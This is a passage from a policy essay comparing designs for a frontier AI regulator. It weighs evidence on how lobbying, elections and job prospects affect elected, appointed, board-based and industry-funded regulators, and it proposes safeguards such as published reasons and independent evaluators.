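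These sums are much smaller than the election spending, but a lobbyist has far fewer people to persuade. Companies can also give money to the person who appoints the regulator. Campaign Legal Center, which advocates stricter limits on political money, reports that the AI industry joined other businesses in giving millions of dollars to President Trump's inauguration.

There is less evidence about people moving between AI companies and government. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired Dan Driscoll, a former secretary of the Army, two months after he left the Pentagon. One case cannot show how common such moves are, and Driscoll did not regulate AI models. A count like Heern's for utility commissioners would be more useful. The pressure on regulators is likely to be strong, because someone who knows how to test frontier models has valuable skills that only a handful of developers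 would hire them for.

### A popular model in October

Suppose a developer plans to release a new version of a popular model in early October of an election year. Government evaluators advise blocking it for two months so the developer can fix a flaw. They estimate the flaw creates a 5 percent chance of a $20 billion cyberattack within a year, for an expected loss of $1 billion. The delay would cost the company and its customers $500 million, so blocking the model is the right decision.

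Voters see the case differently, because the test results are secret and millions of people are waiting for the release. Everybody will know if the regulator blocks it, but if the regulator allows the release, the chance of an attack in the month before the election is only about 0.4 percent.

**An elected regulator** could lose the next election. The best evidence is Leverty and Grace's finding that elected insurance commissioners were much less likely to intervene in the year before an election. It suggests that the regulator would let the release go ahead and perhaps act in November, or would avoid ordering the test at all. But if voters feared AI more than they wanted the new version, the regulator might block even a safe model, much as trial judges gave longer sentences before elections.

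**An appointee removable at will** could lose the job the same day. Appointed insurance commissioners also seemed to hold back, mainly before governors' races decided by less than about 4.8 percentage points. The national popular vote was within that margin in six of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, so a secretary of commerce would have almost as much reason to delay as an elected regulator. The president might instead want to block the model to punish a company that had funded opponents, but none of the studies of utilities or insurers tested for that.

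**A member of a board with protected fixed terms** would have little to lose just before an election. The best evidence for this comes from Washington state, where judges about to retire did not become harsher before elections, though that evidence is about freedom from re-election rather than boards. A board member may still want reappointment or a job with the developer, and Tenekedjieva found that insurance commissioners who later joined the industry had been more lenient. Any such pressure would be greatest near the end of the member's term, whenever that fell.

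A federal board would not have this protection after *Slaughter*. If it voted three to two to block the model, the president could reverse the result by firing two members of the majority, as long as the remaining three could still vote. The firings would attract more attention than a phone call to a secretary of commerce, which gives a board a modest advantage.

**An industry-funded body** that angered the developer could lose the developer's money and, if testing were voluntary, access to its next model. The election would matter less to the body's staff. No study of elected and appointed officials tested this design, so the prediction that it would be lenient depends on a comparison with credit-rating agencies before 2008. That comparison may be too harsh, because those agencies competed for customers and a single AI standards body would not.

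### Comparing the designs

The table applies the evidence to the four designs. Each label describes the quality of the evidence about other kinds of regulator, and applying that evidence to AI adds uncertainty.

| Design | Industry pressure | Partisan pressure | Competence | Public accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected regulator | Campaign money, though angry voters can outweigh it (weakly supported) | Changes decisions before elections (well supported) | Lower on technical work, especially after partisan elections (weakly supported) | Direct, if voters can follow the decisions (weakly supported) |
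| Appointee removable at will | A company has to win over only the president or governor (weakly supported) | Follows that person's interests, especially in close races (weakly supported) | Depends on who appoints (conjecture) | Clear blame, but bundled with every other issue (weakly supported) |
| Board with protected fixed terms | No campaigns to fund, but later jobs matter (weakly supported) | Lowest once members are in office (weakly supported) | Highest, if experts screen the candidates (weakly supported) | Voters cannot remove members (well supported) |
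| Industry-funded body | Highest (weakly supported) | Low, except through the agency that supervises it (conjecture) | Could pay for scarce experts (conjecture) | Lowest (conjecture) |

Only two of the sixteen judgements are well supported, and one of those is part of the design. For decisions about particular dangerous models, the protected board still ranks highest, because the evidence that elections change the timing of decisions is the strongest here.

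The appointee removable at will ranks second and the elected regulator third, but the gap is small. The appointee's advantage is probably competence, since unelected officials did better in the research on judges and city treasurers. Someone who worries more about industry influence than about delay could reasonably rank the elected regulator second. An industry-funded body is the last choice to hold the power to block models, though it could still help build shared testing tools.

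### Rules that could improve any design

A legal duty to act has the best evidence behind it, because it reduced delays among insurance commissioners. An AI law could require the regulator to suspend a model when, for example, two independent laboratories found that it could carry out a specified kind of attack. Lawmakers would struggle to choose a test that will still be meaningful in a year. If they chose a bad one, the law would force the regulator to make wrong decisions.

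A public advocate, like those that represent households in utility rate cases, could argue against a developer that challenges an order. Without security clearance and access to the test results, the advocate would have little evidence to use.

Published reasons would make pandering easier to spot. Sunstein suggests that an AI commission could write classified and unclassified versions of its first report on AI's dangers, and a regulator could do the same for individual decisions. In the unclassified version, it might disclose only that evaluators advised a two-month delay because of a risk of cyberattack, but voters would at least know if it ignored the advice.

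Bans on later employment would address one of the protected board's main weaknesses, but a two-year ban on working for any frontier developer could keep an AI researcher out of much of a fast-changing field.

How much these rules can achieve depends on where the regulator is.

| Rule | US federal government | A state |
|---|---|---|
| Expert shortlist | Congress can recommend names, but probably cannot make the president choose one of them | The list can be binding |
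| Staggered terms | Allowed, but the president can fire members early | Can come with protection from removal |
| Funding outside yearly budgets | Allowed, but an agency head can decline to ask for the money | Allowed, and the head can have protection from removal |
| Public advocate | Allowed, but probably removable by the president if part of the executive branch | Can be independent of the governor |
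| Published reasons | Allowed, except for secret material | Allowed, but the state may never see federal secrets |
| Employment ban | Allowed | Allowed |

Congress could get some of the benefits of a protected board by separating the advice from the decision. Evaluators whom the president could not fire would publish a recommendation on whether to block a model, and the secretary of commerce would decide. The evaluators could work at the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and has a head who serves a single 15-year term and whom the president can't fire. The office could not order a company to do anything, but in this design it would only need to give advice.

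Maskin and Tirole's model supports this combination. Better information about an official's performance helps only if somebody can remove that official, so published advice would do more to discipline a secretary of commerce than to discipline a board protected from removal. Britain's AI Security Institute already has evaluators whom no American president can dismiss. According to Gadinis, it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release, found a general way around the model's safeguards and published the result.

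Congress could also ask for advice before choosing a design. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a temporary commission of legislators, former officials, experts and people from the industry, with six months to make an initial report. Baird wants some safeguards to start immediately, including independent reviewers inside companies. The proposed questions cover the government's role, companies' duties, information-sharing and alliances. They don't cover how to choose the regulator or who could fire them, and the commission should add both.

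States have more freedom. California's legislature could create a protected board, or voters could create an elected AI commissioner by ballot measure, as they did for insurance in 1988. The ballot route is difficult. Of the 2,152 initiatives Californians have proposed since 1911, only 401 reached the ballot, and 35 percent of those passed, according to Klaus and colleagues. Companies can also propose initiatives, as OpenAI did in December 2025 with one on the safety of companion chatbots.

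Federal law might also override a state regulator's orders, and developers could still release a model in every other state or country. Other countries can give a regulator both national powers and protection from removal if their constitutions allow it. That might also help with international agreements. Maskin and Tirole suggest that elected officials may find it harder to make credible promises abroad because they have a reason to please voters at home.

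### The case for letting elected officials decide

The best objection to this ranking also comes from Maskin and Tirole, who leave the gravest decisions, such as going to war, to elected officials because few officials would pander on them. If frontier AI could kill thousands of people, decisions about it seem to belong in that group rather than with decisions about electricity prices.

This reply is strong when the danger is obvious, but an AI regulator would more often face a small chance of a great harm. In the earlier example of pandering, staying in office was worth $88,000 to a commissioner. If blocking a model has a 5 percent chance of preventing a disaster, the commissioner would have to value preventing that disaster at more than $1.76 million to give up the job by blocking the model. Most people would probably value thousands of lives that highly, but they might not feel the same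 about a wave of fraud, or about a disaster they thought the evaluators had exaggerated.

The reply is more convincing about how much risk to accept. No test can show whether better medicine justifies a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe, and the people who would bear the risk have a good claim to decide. Maskin and Tirole also think that officials who do not answer to voters should have narrower powers. A legislature could therefore set the limits on risk and list the dangers that justify blocking a model, and a board or evaluators could judge whether a particular model exceeds those limits.

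Elected officials could keep the final decision through a public override. In the October case, the president could still allow the release, but would have to sign a published statement saying that the evaluators had advised against it.
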